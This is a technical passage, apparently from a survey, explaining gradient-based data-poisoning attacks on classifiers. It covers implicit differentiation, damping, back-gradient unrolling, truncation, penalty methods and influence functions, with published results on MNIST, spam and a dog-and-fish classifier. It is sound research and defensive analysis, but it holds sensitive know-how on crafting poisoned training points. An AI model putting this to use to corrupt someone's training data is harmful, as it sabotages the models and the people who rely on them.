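Arbel and Mairal prove that this map has a derivative near a local minimum, provided that small changes in the data don't alter the type of the surrounding flat region. If training starts at the minimum itself, the derivative is the implicit formula with the Hessian's *pseudoinverse* in place of its inverse. The pseudoinverse inverts the Hessian in its curved directions and returns zero in its flat ones. In the two-weight example, this formula gives $d = 0$, the warm-start response. From any other starting point, the derivative can include movement along the valley floor that the formula omits, such as the $d = 1$ of the cold start.

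When this condition fails, the end point of training can jump. Arbel and Mairal describe a loss shaped like a Mexican hat, with a circular valley of minima. If a slight change in the data keeps the valley level, the end point shifts smoothly. But if the change tilts the valley, some of the minima become saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction. Training that used to stop at one of these points now continues to a distant part of the valley. The attacker can't predict this jump from a derivative, however accurately they compute it.

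### What damping does to the response

A common remedy is *damping*, which replaces the Hessian $H$ with $H + \epsilon I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. This changes the contribution of a direction with curvature $\lambda$ to the inverse from $1/\lambda$ to $1/(\lambda+\epsilon)$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the contribution of a direction with curvature 1 falls only from 1 to 0.91, while that of a direction with curvature 0.001 falls from 1,000 to 9.9. Damping stabilizes the calculation by discounting the nearly flat directions.

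At the solution $(1,0)$ of the two-weight example, the damped response is

$$-(H+\epsilon I)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial w\,\partial x} = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac{1}{1+\epsilon} & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ the top-left entry is $-0.91$ instead of $-1$, and with $\epsilon = 1$ it is $-0.5$. The bottom row is zero for every $\epsilon$. Damping thus makes a singular Hessian invertible, and the result is a shrunken version of the warm-start answer.

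Vicol and colleagues show that the damped formula gives the exact response of a different training problem, one with an added penalty on moving away from the current solution. Ordinary weight decay penalizes distance from zero instead, and the resulting response is very different. If the victim trained with a penalty of $\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\|w\|^2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the solution would be unique and the second weight's response to the second coordinate would be 0.91, close to the cold-start value of 1. Adding 0.1 to the Hessian at the unpenalized solution gives a response of 0.

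Damping is also sensitive to unfinished training. Suppose the attacker stops at $w = (0.99, 0)$, one percent short of the minimum. If a run from $(0,0)$ stops at the same step, the true response of the second weight is 0.99. The damped formula divides the remaining error of 0.01 by the damping constant $\epsilon$, so its estimate goes from 0.1 for $\epsilon = 0.1$ to 10 for $\epsilon = 0.001$.

Many attackers apply damping unintentionally. A network's Hessian is too large to invert, so they approximate the inverse with the first $K$ terms of a series. Vicol and colleagues note that stopping the series early behaves much like damping with $\epsilon = 1/(\alpha K)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size in the series. In their regression test, 13 adjustable training points had to make the fitted curve pass through one target point. Different values of $K$ led to different training sets, but all of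 them hit the target. A distorted gradient can therefore still succeed when many datasets would work. However, the cruder approximations needed larger values in the training set, which would be a disadvantage for an attacker who has to stay within pixel limits.

A newer method, from *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), gradually removes the damping by shrinking the added multiple of the identity as the search proceeds. It also perturbs the inner training so that it escapes saddle points. In the paper's small example, the inner loss is $\tfrac14 y^4 - \tfrac12 xy^2$ and the outer player minimizes $(x-2)^2 + y^2$. At $x = 2$, $y = 0$, the inner gradient is zero and the outer loss is 0, its lowest possible value. But the inner loss has a local maximum in $y$ there, so training would move away from that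 point. The lowest outer loss that training can produce is 1.75, at $x = 1.5$. An attacker who checks only for a zero training gradient could make the same mistake and optimize against a model that no victim would end up with. Under its assumptions, the method guarantees a local minimum, but not the one that a particular victim reaches.

### How hard the worst case is

Without a strongly convex inner problem, the outer objective can jump even when everything else is simple. *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Zhang, 2023) uses an example from 1987 in which the inner problem is convex but not strongly convex. The inner problem is to choose $y$ between 0 and 1 to minimize $xy$, and the outer loss is $x^2+y^2$. The inner solution is $y=0$ for any positive $x$ and $y=1$ for any negative $x$. As $x$ falls through zero, the outer loss therefore jumps from 0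 to 1, and the gradient on either side does not indicate the jump.

A unique inner solution doesn't fully solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues construct a smooth inner problem with exactly one solution, whose variables form a long chain. When the algorithm starts from zero, each gradient step passes information only one link along the chain, and the outer loss depends only on the far half. For any fixed number of steps, they can make the chain long enough that every hypergradient the algorithm computes is zero, so the search never moves, even though the true outer objective is the parabola $(x+1)^2/2$. The result covers a broad class of algorithms, including standard forms of implicit differentiation and unrolling.

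They also identify a tractable case using the *Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition*, which requires the squared gradient to be at least proportional to the gap between the current loss and its minimum. The condition allows a valley of solutions but rules out saddle points and poor local minima. If the inner loss satisfies it both alone and with a small multiple of the outer loss added, a simple gradient method works about as fast as on an ordinary nonconvex problem.

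The second requirement means that adding a small amount of the outer loss can shift the set of tied solutions only slightly. If some of these solutions had a lower outer loss than others, even a small amount would break the tie and eliminate the rest. The guarantee therefore applies only when all the tied solutions have the same outer loss. Poisoning is difficult because the tied solutions differ in outer loss.

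*Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2024) shows that almost any *lower semicontinuous* function can be the outer objective of a bilevel problem with smooth inner and outer losses. A lower semicontinuous function may jump, as long as it takes the lower value at the jump. Requiring the inner problem to be convex doesn't help much, because polynomial losses can still produce outer objectives made of polynomial pieces with any number of jumps between them.

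Their second result concerns computing time. For polynomials of degree at most five, with the inner variables confined to a box, deciding whether the best outer value falls below a given threshold is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard. This is one level above NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly, because even checking a proposed answer involves solving the inner problem globally. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) proves NP-hardness even when both levels are linear and the outer player controls a single number, compared with the 784 pixel values an attacker controls by adding one MNIST image.

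Under standard complexity assumptions, these theorems rule out an efficient method that works on every bilevel problem, but they don't show that poisoning a ResNet is hard. The hard cases are deliberately constructed. Training a network is also intractable in the worst case, yet gradient descent routinely does it. An attacker needs only harmful poisons, not the best possible ones. If a search for poisons failed for reasons like these, that wouldn't mean the network was robust.

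Positive results for networks remain narrow. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) restores uniqueness by treating the inner solution as a prediction function rather than a set of weights. When training minimizes squared error over a whole probability distribution, the best function is unique even if many sets of weights produce it. The paper then bounds the error from using a finite sample, but only for two-layer networks wide enough to train almost like linear models. In its experiments outside that regime, the outcome again depended on the initial weights.

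## Differentiating through the training steps with back-gradient optimization

Unrolling does not require a unique solution or an invertible Hessian. The attacker has to differentiate through every training step, but the resulting gradient applies to the weights that the training run reaches, even if other solutions exist.

### Carrying the derivative forward

Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ updates the weights by

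$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w F(w_t, p).$$

The poisoned point $p$ affects $w_{t+1}$ directly, through the gradient at this step, and also through $w_t$, which already depends on $p$ because of the earlier steps. If $R_t$ stands for the response $dw_t/dp$, the chain rule gives

$$R_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,R_t \;-\; \eta\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial w\,\partial p},$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian at $w_t$. The initial weights don't depend on the poison, so $R_0 = 0$. Each step then multiplies the response so far by $I - \eta H_t$ and adds the poison's new effect.

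In the ten-point example, the Hessian is 10 and the mixed derivative is $-1$. With a step size of 0.05, the rule becomes $R_{t+1} = 0.5R_t + 0.05$. It reproduces the responses of 0.05 and 0.075 after one and two steps, then approaches the implicit gradient's value of 0.1.

Unrolling also determines how the second weight in the two-weight example responds to the second coordinate of the training example, which the implicit formula couldn't do. When training starts from $(0,0)$, each step adds $\eta(1-w_1)$ to that response, where $w_1$ is the first weight. This is also the distance $w_1$ moves in that step. Since $w_1$ moves from 0 to 1 over training, the total response is 1, which is the correct cold-start answer.

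In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) use the same recursion to predict how a model would change if one training example had less weight. They note that unrolling tends to predict such changes better than influence functions do, but takes more computation.

### Working backward instead

The response $R_t$ has one row per weight and one column per pixel. For a network with 450,000 weights and a single MNIST image, that is about 350 million numbers to update at every step. Attackers therefore usually work backward through the training steps, starting from the gradient of the validation loss at the final weights, a vector with one entry per weight. At each step they multiply the vector by the mixed derivative to get that step's contribution to the pixel gradients, then multiply the vector by $I - \eta H_t$ to move one step earlier. They don't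 have to construct the Hessian, because they can approximate its product with the vector using the difference between two training gradients at slightly different weights.

The backward pass needs the weights from every training step, in reverse order. ResNet-18 has 11 million weights, which take up 44 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. Training it on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes over the data, in batches of 128 images, takes about 78,000 steps. Storing the weights from every step would take about 3.4 terabytes, not counting activations, the intermediate values the network computes for each image.

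The attacker can reduce the memory needed by doing more computation. With *checkpointing*, the attacker saves the weights only occasionally and recomputes the steps in between when the backward pass reaches them. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) reports that storage then grows with the square root of the number of steps, while computing time roughly doubles. For the ResNet-18 run, about 280 checkpoints would take 12 gigabytes, and the recomputed steps between two of them would take another 12. Engstrom and colleagues later reduced the storage further with a method called REPLAY.

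### Retracing the weights

Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, avoided most of the storage by running training in reverse. They wanted to tune training settings such as learning rates, but they also optimized the pixels of ten initially blank MNIST images to make a useful training set. They trained by gradient descent with momentum, in which the weights have a velocity that decays a little at each step. With exact arithmetic, the final weights and velocity are enough to undo each step and recover the whole path.

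This fails badly on a real computer. If the velocity decays by a factor of 0.9 per step, each step discards some of its smallest digits. Undoing the step means dividing by 0.9, which magnifies the resulting error, by a factor of about 38,000 over 100 steps. The difficulty is inherent in optimization because training brings many starting points to similar end points, so the start can't be recovered from the end point alone. Maclaurin and colleagues solved this by storing only the discarded digits, which at a decay of 0.9 takes about 200 times less memory than storing the weights at every step.

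Muñoz-González and colleagues applied this idea to poisoning in 2017 and called it *back-gradient optimization*. They used plain gradient descent with a fixed step size and stopped training after a limited number of steps, between 60 and 200 in the experiments where they report the number. To reverse a step, they added the training gradient to the weights instead of subtracting it.

The published reversal is only approximate because it uses the gradient at the later weights, while the original step used the gradient at the earlier ones. In the ten-point example with $p = 5$ and a step size of 0.05, training moves the weight from 0 to 0.25 and then to 0.375. Reversing the last step gives 0.3125, not 0.25. With a step size of 0.005, it gives 0.0262 instead of 0.025, so the error shrinks quickly as the step size decreases. The error doesn't affect the hypergradient in this example because the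 Hessian is the same everywhere, but a network's Hessian changes with its weights.

### Results on simple models and on a deep network

Muñoz-González and colleagues first attacked spam and ransomware detectors. They tested logistic regression, Adaline (an older linear classifier), and a neural network with a single hidden layer of ten neurons. The spam data contained 4,601 emails, each described by the presence or absence of 54 words, and the ransomware data contained 1,079 programs with 400 features each. For both tasks, they trained each model on 100 examples and added up to 20 poisoned ones.

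With 15% of the training data poisoned, the linear models' error on spam rose to as much as 30%, and the small network's rose to 25%. On ransomware, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models. A hidden layer was therefore not enough to protect a model. But this network had fewer than 600 weights on the spam data, and 15% is a large fraction to poison.

On MNIST, with 1,000 training images, 60 poisoned images almost doubled the error of logistic regression. Adding images with random wrong labels raised the error much less. When the attacker instead tried to make the model classify 8s as 3s, 40 poisoned images raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

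Muñoz-González and colleagues ran a smaller test on a deep network. They used a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights, trained on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. They added ten poisoned images, slightly under 1% of the training data, and repeated the experiment on five random splits. The network's error rose slightly, but not significantly. Under the same conditions, logistic regression's error rose from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% after random label flips. They concluded that deep networks seemed more resilient, at least in this simple case and against so little poison, and called for a more systematic evaluation. Lu and colleagues later reran the attack on all of MNIST.

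The poisoned images suggest another explanation. Those made for logistic regression had visibly changed, while those made for the network looked the same as the originals. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that this might reflect the shape of the network's decision function, since tiny changes to an image can also fool a network at test time. But a search with a tiny or misleading hypergradient would also leave its images almost unchanged. The attack would then amount to adding ordinary images with wrong labels, which also had no substantial effect on this network.

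Poisons made for logistic regression had no effect on the network, and poisons made for the network had little effect on logistic regression, about the same as random label flips.

### One poison at a time

Muñoz-González and colleagues optimized one poisoned point at a time, holding the others fixed, and went through the whole set twice. Earlier attacks on convex models made the same simplification. Every change to a point requires another training run and backward pass, so the amount of computation grows with the number of points.

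This is manageable for ten points, but poisoning all of MNIST at 3% of the clean data means optimizing 1,800 points. Two passes over them, with one gradient step per visit, would require 3,600 training runs, each followed by a backward pass. If each run took a minute, the training runs alone would take two and a half days. A real search would take longer because it needs more than one step per visit.

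The attacker can avoid most of this computation because the vector carried backward is the same for every poisoned point, and only the multiplication by the mixed derivative differs. One backward pass can therefore produce gradients for all 1,800 points, with modest extra computation per point. Updating the points together also lets each one adjust as the others change, instead of holding the others fixed.

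### Derivatives that vanish or explode

A faster computer doesn't help if the derivative is useless. At every step, the backward pass multiplies its vector by $I - \eta H_t$. With a step size of 0.1, this multiplies the vector's component in a direction of constant curvature $h$ by $1 - 0.1h$.

| Curvature $h$ | Factor per step | Size after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | about 0.00003 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
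| −1 | 1.1 | about 13,800 |
| 21 | −1.1 | about 13,800 |

The shrinkage in the first row is usually harmless. It means that a disturbance from 100 steps earlier no longer affects training, as expected when all runs converge to the same minimum. The recent steps still contribute, and their contributions add up to the implicit gradient.

Where the loss has negative curvature, the weights are on a ridge and training amplifies any sideways push. Based on the derivative, if changing a pixel shifts the weights by one millionth at the start of the 100 steps, the shift grows to 0.014 by the end. This is correct for very small changes, but a larger change soon takes the run to a part of the loss surface with a different curvature, and the prediction fails. Convex losses have no negative curvature, so this growth can't occur when the victim is logistic regression.

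The case in the last row can occur even on a convex loss. If the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 20 for a step size of 0.1, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. On a purely quadratic loss, the weights would diverge, and the victim would notice and choose a smaller step. When researchers train networks by gradient descent on the full dataset, however, the largest curvature often rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays near there, while the loss continues to fall over the long run. The weights oscillate in the direction of largest curvature without diverging.

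Near this limit the factor is close to $-1$, so the derivative in that direction flips sign at each step and barely shrinks. If the curvature stayed just 1% above the limit, the derivative would grow about sevenfold in 100 steps and 400-million-fold in 1,000. In practice the curvature moves above and below the limit, so it is hard to predict how much the derivative will grow or shrink.

Maclaurin and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a network with two hidden layers for only 50 steps. At high learning rates, the gradient of the final loss with respect to the learning rate no longer indicated the overall trend. To handle this, they started from small learning rates and stopped the search when the gradient began to grow.

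### A correct gradient that points nowhere useful

In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found the same failure in simulated robots, packed disks and neural network training. In each case, a program applies a rule many times, so the gradient contains a product of matrices, one per application. If the matrices' largest eigenvalues (the factors by which they stretch certain directions) typically exceed 1, the product grows exponentially. The system is then *chaotic*, meaning tiny differences at the start grow into large ones.

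In their neural-network experiment, Metz and colleagues used a *learned optimizer*, a small network that decides how to update another network's weights. They let it train a small network on a fixed batch of MNIST images and differentiated the average loss with respect to the optimizer's settings. This loss varied smoothly with the settings over a few training steps but became jagged in places over many steps, even though the experiment involved no randomness. The loss stayed smooth along many of the directions in which they varied the settings, and they chose the direction they show from ten candidates to illustrate the instability.

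They illustrate the effect with the function

$$\ell(x) = 0.1\sin(xw/\pi) + (x/10)^2 + 0.1,$$

a wide bowl with ripples on it. Increasing $w$ makes the ripples narrower but not taller. At $x = 5$ the bowl has a slope of 0.1. With $w = 100$, the slope of the ripples swings between about $-3.2$ and $3.2$, so the exact derivative says almost nothing about which way the bowl descends.

Averaging the function over nearby values of $x$ removes the ripples. In the learned-optimizer experiment, averaging over slightly perturbed settings also produced a smooth loss. But averaging exact gradients is an inefficient way to find the slope of the smoothed function, because the gradients can grow exponentially with the number of steps, while the error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of samples. Metz and colleagues recommend estimating the slope from the loss values alone in such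 cases. That method becomes less efficient as the number of adjustable values grows, and even ten MNIST images have 7,840 pixels to adjust.

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's seed has reason to average over training runs, because the poisons need to do harm in a typical run. Averaging may also smooth out some of the ripples. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead followed the gradient of a single run at a time. A later attack, MetaPoison, unrolls only two training steps and averages over many networks.

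Implicit differentiation avoids the long product of matrices, but Metz and colleagues point out that it doesn't solve the problem of chaotic training. It is well defined only if training converges to a single fixed point, which a chaotic run doesn't do reliably.

### Measuring chaos in network training

More recent work measures how sensitive training is to small changes in the initial weights. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) estimates Lyapunov exponents, the rates at which training runs with almost identical initial weights move apart. If the exponent is positive, the gap grows exponentially. In a small network, the average exponent became positive as the learning rate increased, and training was most efficient near the learning rate at which every starting position had a positive exponent. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training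 Dynamics* (2026) describes the same pattern. On average, training needed the fewest passes over the data to reach 90% validation accuracy at learning rates where nearly 100% of starting positions were sensitive.

These experiments perturb the initial weights, whereas an attacker perturbs the data. The result still applies because a change in the data shifts the weights at some step, and later steps multiply that shift by the same matrices. The result also means that an attacker can't just use a tiny learning rate to keep the gradient stable. A victim who wants to train quickly will tend to choose a learning rate at which runs diverge, so the attacker would be optimizing poisons for more stable training than the victim's.

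*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) separates this sensitivity from ordinary randomness by fixing the training noise, such as the order of the data, and slightly perturbing the initial weights. Comparing the trained networks shows that they are highly sensitive to the perturbation. Ordinary training adds further randomness, so two real runs can differ by at least this much.

### Going back only a few steps

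An attacker can train the model fully but carry the derivative back through only the last $K$ steps, which limits both the resources needed to compute the derivative and how large it can grow. Shaban and colleagues showed that the error from this *truncation* shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows if the inner loss is strongly convex around the last steps and the step size is small enough.

With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, for example, the last 50 steps supply 99.5% of the full response. With a curvature of 0.01 they supply only about 5%, because a nearly flat direction retains the effects of much earlier steps. Shaban and colleagues show that, once training has converged, truncating is equivalent to keeping the first $K$ terms of the series for the inverse Hessian, so it acts much like damping.

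Shaban and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, even a single backward step gives a direction that improves the outer objective. One condition is that the outer loss doesn't depend on the adjustable values in a way that conflicts with their effect through training. Poisoning meets this condition because the poisoned points aren't in the validation set. But the proof also requires at least as many adjustable values as weights, and a single MNIST image has far fewer pixels than the convolutional network has weights. They conjecture that this requirement can be relaxed when more than one backward step is taken. In their experiments on tuning training settings and on learning from few examples, truncation usually performed about as well as the full calculation, with half the computing time.

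Truncation fails in the two-weight example, where the loss has a flat direction. The second weight's response comes entirely from the steps before the model fits its training example. Over 100 steps with a step size of 0.1, the full response is almost exactly 1, but the last 50 steps contribute only 0.005. An attacker who keeps only those 50 steps gets nearly the warm-start answer of 0, even though the victim trains from scratch. A network that has fitted its training set may have the same problem, since its errors late in training are small and the poisons may have had most of their influence earlier.

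### Stopping training early

Back-gradient optimization shortens the calculation differently, by differentiating through every step of a short training run. If the victim trains for longer, the derivative is correct only for the attacker's briefly trained model, which differs from the victim's.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, measured how optimizing over a short run affects the learning rates chosen. They optimized the learning-rate schedule of an MNIST network to give the lowest loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The schedule chosen for 100 steps did well at first, but its training loss after 20,000 steps was more than a thousand times that of the schedule chosen for 20,000 steps.

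The bias arises when the gradients are noisy and some directions are much steeper than others. Cutting the learning rate quickly suppresses the noise in the steep directions, which lowers the loss immediately. But it also slows progress in the flat directions, where most of the later improvement would come from. In a simulated problem with 1,000 dimensions, a schedule that minimized the loss one step ahead ended at a loss of 63.9, while one optimized for the full 250 steps reached 4.3. Looking one step ahead was no worse when there was no noise or when the curvature was equal in every direction.

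Flat directions pose a similar problem in poisoning, which Wu and colleagues didn't study. After 60 steps with a step size of 0.1, training has covered 99.8% of the distance to the minimum in a direction with curvature 1, but only about 6% in a direction with curvature 0.01. An attacker who stops at that point mostly sees how the poisons affect the steep directions. The attacker may then choose poisons that disrupt a half-trained network that would recover with more training, and miss poisons that do their damage slowly.

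### Replacing the training run with a penalty

Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, avoid both unrolling and matrix inversion. They treat the weights and the poisons as variables in a single problem and add a penalty for weights at which the training gradient isn't zero. In the notation used here, the attacker minimizes

$$-L(D_{val}, w) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big\|\nabla_w F(w, p)\big\|^2.$$

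The method alternates between updating the weights and updating the poisons, while gradually increasing $\gamma$. A large $\gamma$ forces the weights close to a point where training could have stopped.

The attacker gets the hypergradient without a separate calculation. At the best weights for a given $p$ and $\gamma$, the pull toward a higher validation loss balances the penalty, which leaves a small training gradient of $\gamma^{-1}H^{-1}\nabla_w L(D_{val}, w)$ that already contains the inverse Hessian. When the attacker differentiates the penalty with respect to $p$, $\gamma$ cancels, and the result is the implicit gradient at those weights. In the ten-point example with $p = 5$ and $\gamma = 1$, the weight settles at 0.510 instead of 0.5, and the hypergradient is 0.102 instead of the true 0.1. Both errors approach zero as $\gamma$ grows.

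The storage doesn't increase with the number of training steps. On small quadratic problems, the method found the solution with a single weight update between changes to the outer variables. Unrolling converged to wrong answers even with ten updates and needed about 100 to find the right one.

Mehra and Hamm repeated the 2017 MNIST experiment on logistic regression. They used 1,000 training images and optimized up to 60 poisoned images together. They also tried an approximate form of implicit differentiation that solves the linear system iteratively. The table gives test accuracy, which was 87% without poison.

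| Poisoned points | Label flipping | Back-gradient | Approximate implicit gradient | Penalty method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86.7% | 85% | 82.1% | 83.3% |
| 3% | 85.2% | 82% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| 6% | 84.6% | 79% | 66.9% | 67.6% |

At 6% poison, back-gradient optimization lowered the model's accuracy by 8 points, and the two newer attacks lowered it by 19 to 20. Mehra and Hamm took the back-gradient figures from the 2017 paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. Even so, the original attack was probably far from the worst case for logistic regression, where its gradients should have been most reliable. Its failure on the convolutional network is therefore weak evidence that the network was robust.

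In both of the penalty method's poisoning experiments, the victim trained only a convex model, so the results don't show whether the method works when the victim trains a deep network. The first used logistic regression with about 8,000 weights. The second was a targeted attack on a classifier of dogs and fish, for which Mehra and Hamm took a large pretrained network, Inception-v3, and retrained only its final layer, with about 4,000 weights. One slightly altered, correctly labeled image was enough to change the prediction on a chosen photograph, with less distortion than an earlier method needed.

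They applied the method to a network with 36 million weights, but to reduce the influence of mislabeled training images, not to poison the network. The method required so much computation that they could make only one weight update between changes to the outer variables.

Poisoning a network of that size would also bring back the problem of multiple solutions. Mehra and Hamm note that when training has several solutions, their method finds the one that is best for the outer objective. This is the optimistic version of the bilevel problem, in which an attack on a large network can appear to succeed with hardly any change to the poisons.

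## Influence functions on deep networks

Unrolling requires a record of the whole training run and can produce exploding derivatives, whereas an influence function needs only the final weights. It estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less in the training loss, using the same inverse Hessian as the implicit gradient. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s to diagnose small linear models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to much larger models and used it to build a poisoning attack.

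### Reweighting and altering a training example

Let $F(w)$ be the total training loss, $w_*$ its minimum, and $\ell(z,w)$ the loss on a single training example $z$. If $z$ gets extra weight $\epsilon$, training minimizes $F(w) + \epsilon\,\ell(z,w)$. The gradient of this sum must be zero at the new minimum, and differentiating that condition gives the influence of $z$ on the weights:

$$\frac{dw_*}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_w \ell(z, w_*).$$

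Setting $\epsilon = -1$ removes the example, so the formula predicts the effect of removal without retraining. Multiplying the predicted change in the weights by the gradient of the validation loss gives the predicted change in that loss.

In the ten-point example with $p = 5$, the trained weight is 0.5, the Hessian is 10, and the gradient of the loss on $p$ is $0.5 - 5 = -4.5$. Dividing the gradient by the Hessian gives an estimated change of $-0.45$ in the trained weight when $p$ is removed. The true change is $-0.5$, because the nine remaining points average zero. The estimate is slightly off because it uses a derivative, which is exact only for tiny changes in the loss weight of $p$, to predict the effect of removing $p$ completely.

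Altering an example amounts to removing $z$ and adding a modified version $z'$, so the estimated change in the weights is $-H^{-1}\big(\nabla_w\ell(z',w_*) - \nabla_w\ell(z,w_*)\big)$. For small changes to the pixels, this becomes the implicit gradient used in the earlier attacks on support vector machines and logistic regression, and Koh and Liang point out that their attack is mathematically equivalent to those. The attacker computes the gradient, changes the pixels in the direction that raises the test loss, and repeats.

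Koh and Liang's main advance was in scale. They approximate the inverse Hessian's effect with repeated Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. For logistic regression on MNIST, their predictions closely matched the results of retraining.

### An attack on the last layer of a network

Koh and Liang attacked a dog-and-fish classifier built from Inception-v3, the pretrained network that Mehra and Hamm later also used. The training set had 900 images of each animal. For each correctly classified test image, they tried to change the prediction by slightly altering one or more training images. They took 100 small gradient steps and retrained the model after each one. The alterations had to be small enough to disappear when the image was rounded to 8-bit pixel values.

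Altering one training image changed the prediction on 335 of the 591 test images, or 57%. Altering two changed it on 77%, and altering ten, about 0.6% of the training set, changed it on all but one. In another test, altering a single training image changed the predictions on 16 of 30 photographs of the same dog.

These are targeted attacks, and the victim retrained only the top layer of the network. The other layers were frozen, so they computed a fixed function from an image to a list of features. Training the top layer on those features is logistic regression, which is convex. The attacker has to differentiate through the frozen layers to find how a pixel affects the features, but this is ordinary backpropagation. The hard factor in the hypergradient involves only the top layer.

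The frozen layers also helped the attacker. The pixel changes were less than 1% of the typical distance between a training image and the center of its class, but in the feature space they were about as large as the typical distance there. If the victim also trained the lower layers, the features could change, and the attacker would have to predict that change as well.

Koh and Liang observed that the attack moved training images in directions where the data vary little. Few other examples constrain the model there, so a single image can have a large effect. They expected the attack to become harder as the training set grows.

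### Comparing the estimates with retraining

Koh and Liang also tested their estimates on a complete convolutional network with only 2,616 weights. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) investigated whether the correlation held for larger networks.

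For each network, they chose a test image and found the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss. They removed these one at a time, continued training from the trained weights for 6% of the original number of steps, and measured how the test image's loss changed. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the estimates and these measurements. It compares only the order of the values, so it is 1 if both lists rank the training images identically and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The "hardest" test image has the highest loss, and the "median" image is in the middle when the test images are ranked by loss.

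| Network | MNIST, hardest | MNIST, median | MNIST, hardest, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, hardest | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, hardest, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

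The estimates were good for the small network and mostly got worse as the networks became deeper. Weight decay improved the estimates on MNIST, but those for VGG13 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were better without it. Accuracy also depended on the test image. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.36 for the hardest image and 0.09 for the median one. The low correlation for the median image is a problem for an indiscriminate attacker, who has to change predictions on images that the network currently gets right.

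To separate these effects from errors in inverting the Hessian, Basu and colleagues trained tiny networks on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, where they could compute the Hessian exactly. The correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images they tried. But the measurements were unreliable. Training for the same extra time without removing anything lowered the loss on one of the test images by 0.679, a change that can easily hide the effect of removing a single training image.

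Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argued that the validation procedure might be causing the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They also criticized the use of Spearman correlation, showing that it was about 0.85 both in a case where the estimates followed the true changes closely and in one where they deviated substantially. When they continued training an MNIST network after removing an example, its test loss jumped sharply, suggesting that the network had left its original minimum.

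The reply from Epifano and colleagues is only partly convincing. In the Iris experiment they retrained only the top layer and computed influence only for that layer, which makes the problem convex again and may explain why depth didn't matter. Their larger networks still showed a sharp drop in correlation. The objection to Spearman correlation also applies to good scores, since the correlation can be high even when the sizes of the predicted effects are badly wrong. They conclude that the accuracy of influence functions remains unclear, and say they couldn't determine exactly where the validation procedure fails.

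### What the estimates approximate

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement between influence functions and retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between a warm start, which the formula approximates, and a cold start.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts as a penalty on moving away from the current weights.
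- The non-convergence gap appears when training stopped early. Retraining then also includes the effect of further training, which has nothing to do with the removed example.
- Linearization error comes from replacing a curved response with a straight line.
- Solver error comes from inverting the Hessian only approximately.

They measured each part of the disagreement by how much it changed the network's outputs on the training data. The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the disagreement on every task they tried. For most networks, linearization and solver errors were at least ten times smaller.

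The large gaps exist because the formula answers a different question from the one retraining answers. Bae and colleagues call the quantity that it does approximate the *proximal Bregman response function*. Up to a constant factor, it is the set of weights that minimizes

$$\sum_i D_i(w, w_s) \;-\; \epsilon\,\ell(z,w) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w - w_s\|^2,$$

where $w_s$ are the current weights, whether or not training has converged. The term $D_i$ penalizes changes to the prediction on training example $i$. With squared error, it has the same effect as replacing every training label with the model's current prediction. The middle term raises the loss on $z$, to imitate removing it, and the last term keeps the weights close to where they are. So the function describes how the model would change if it had to do worse on $z$ while otherwise staying much the same.

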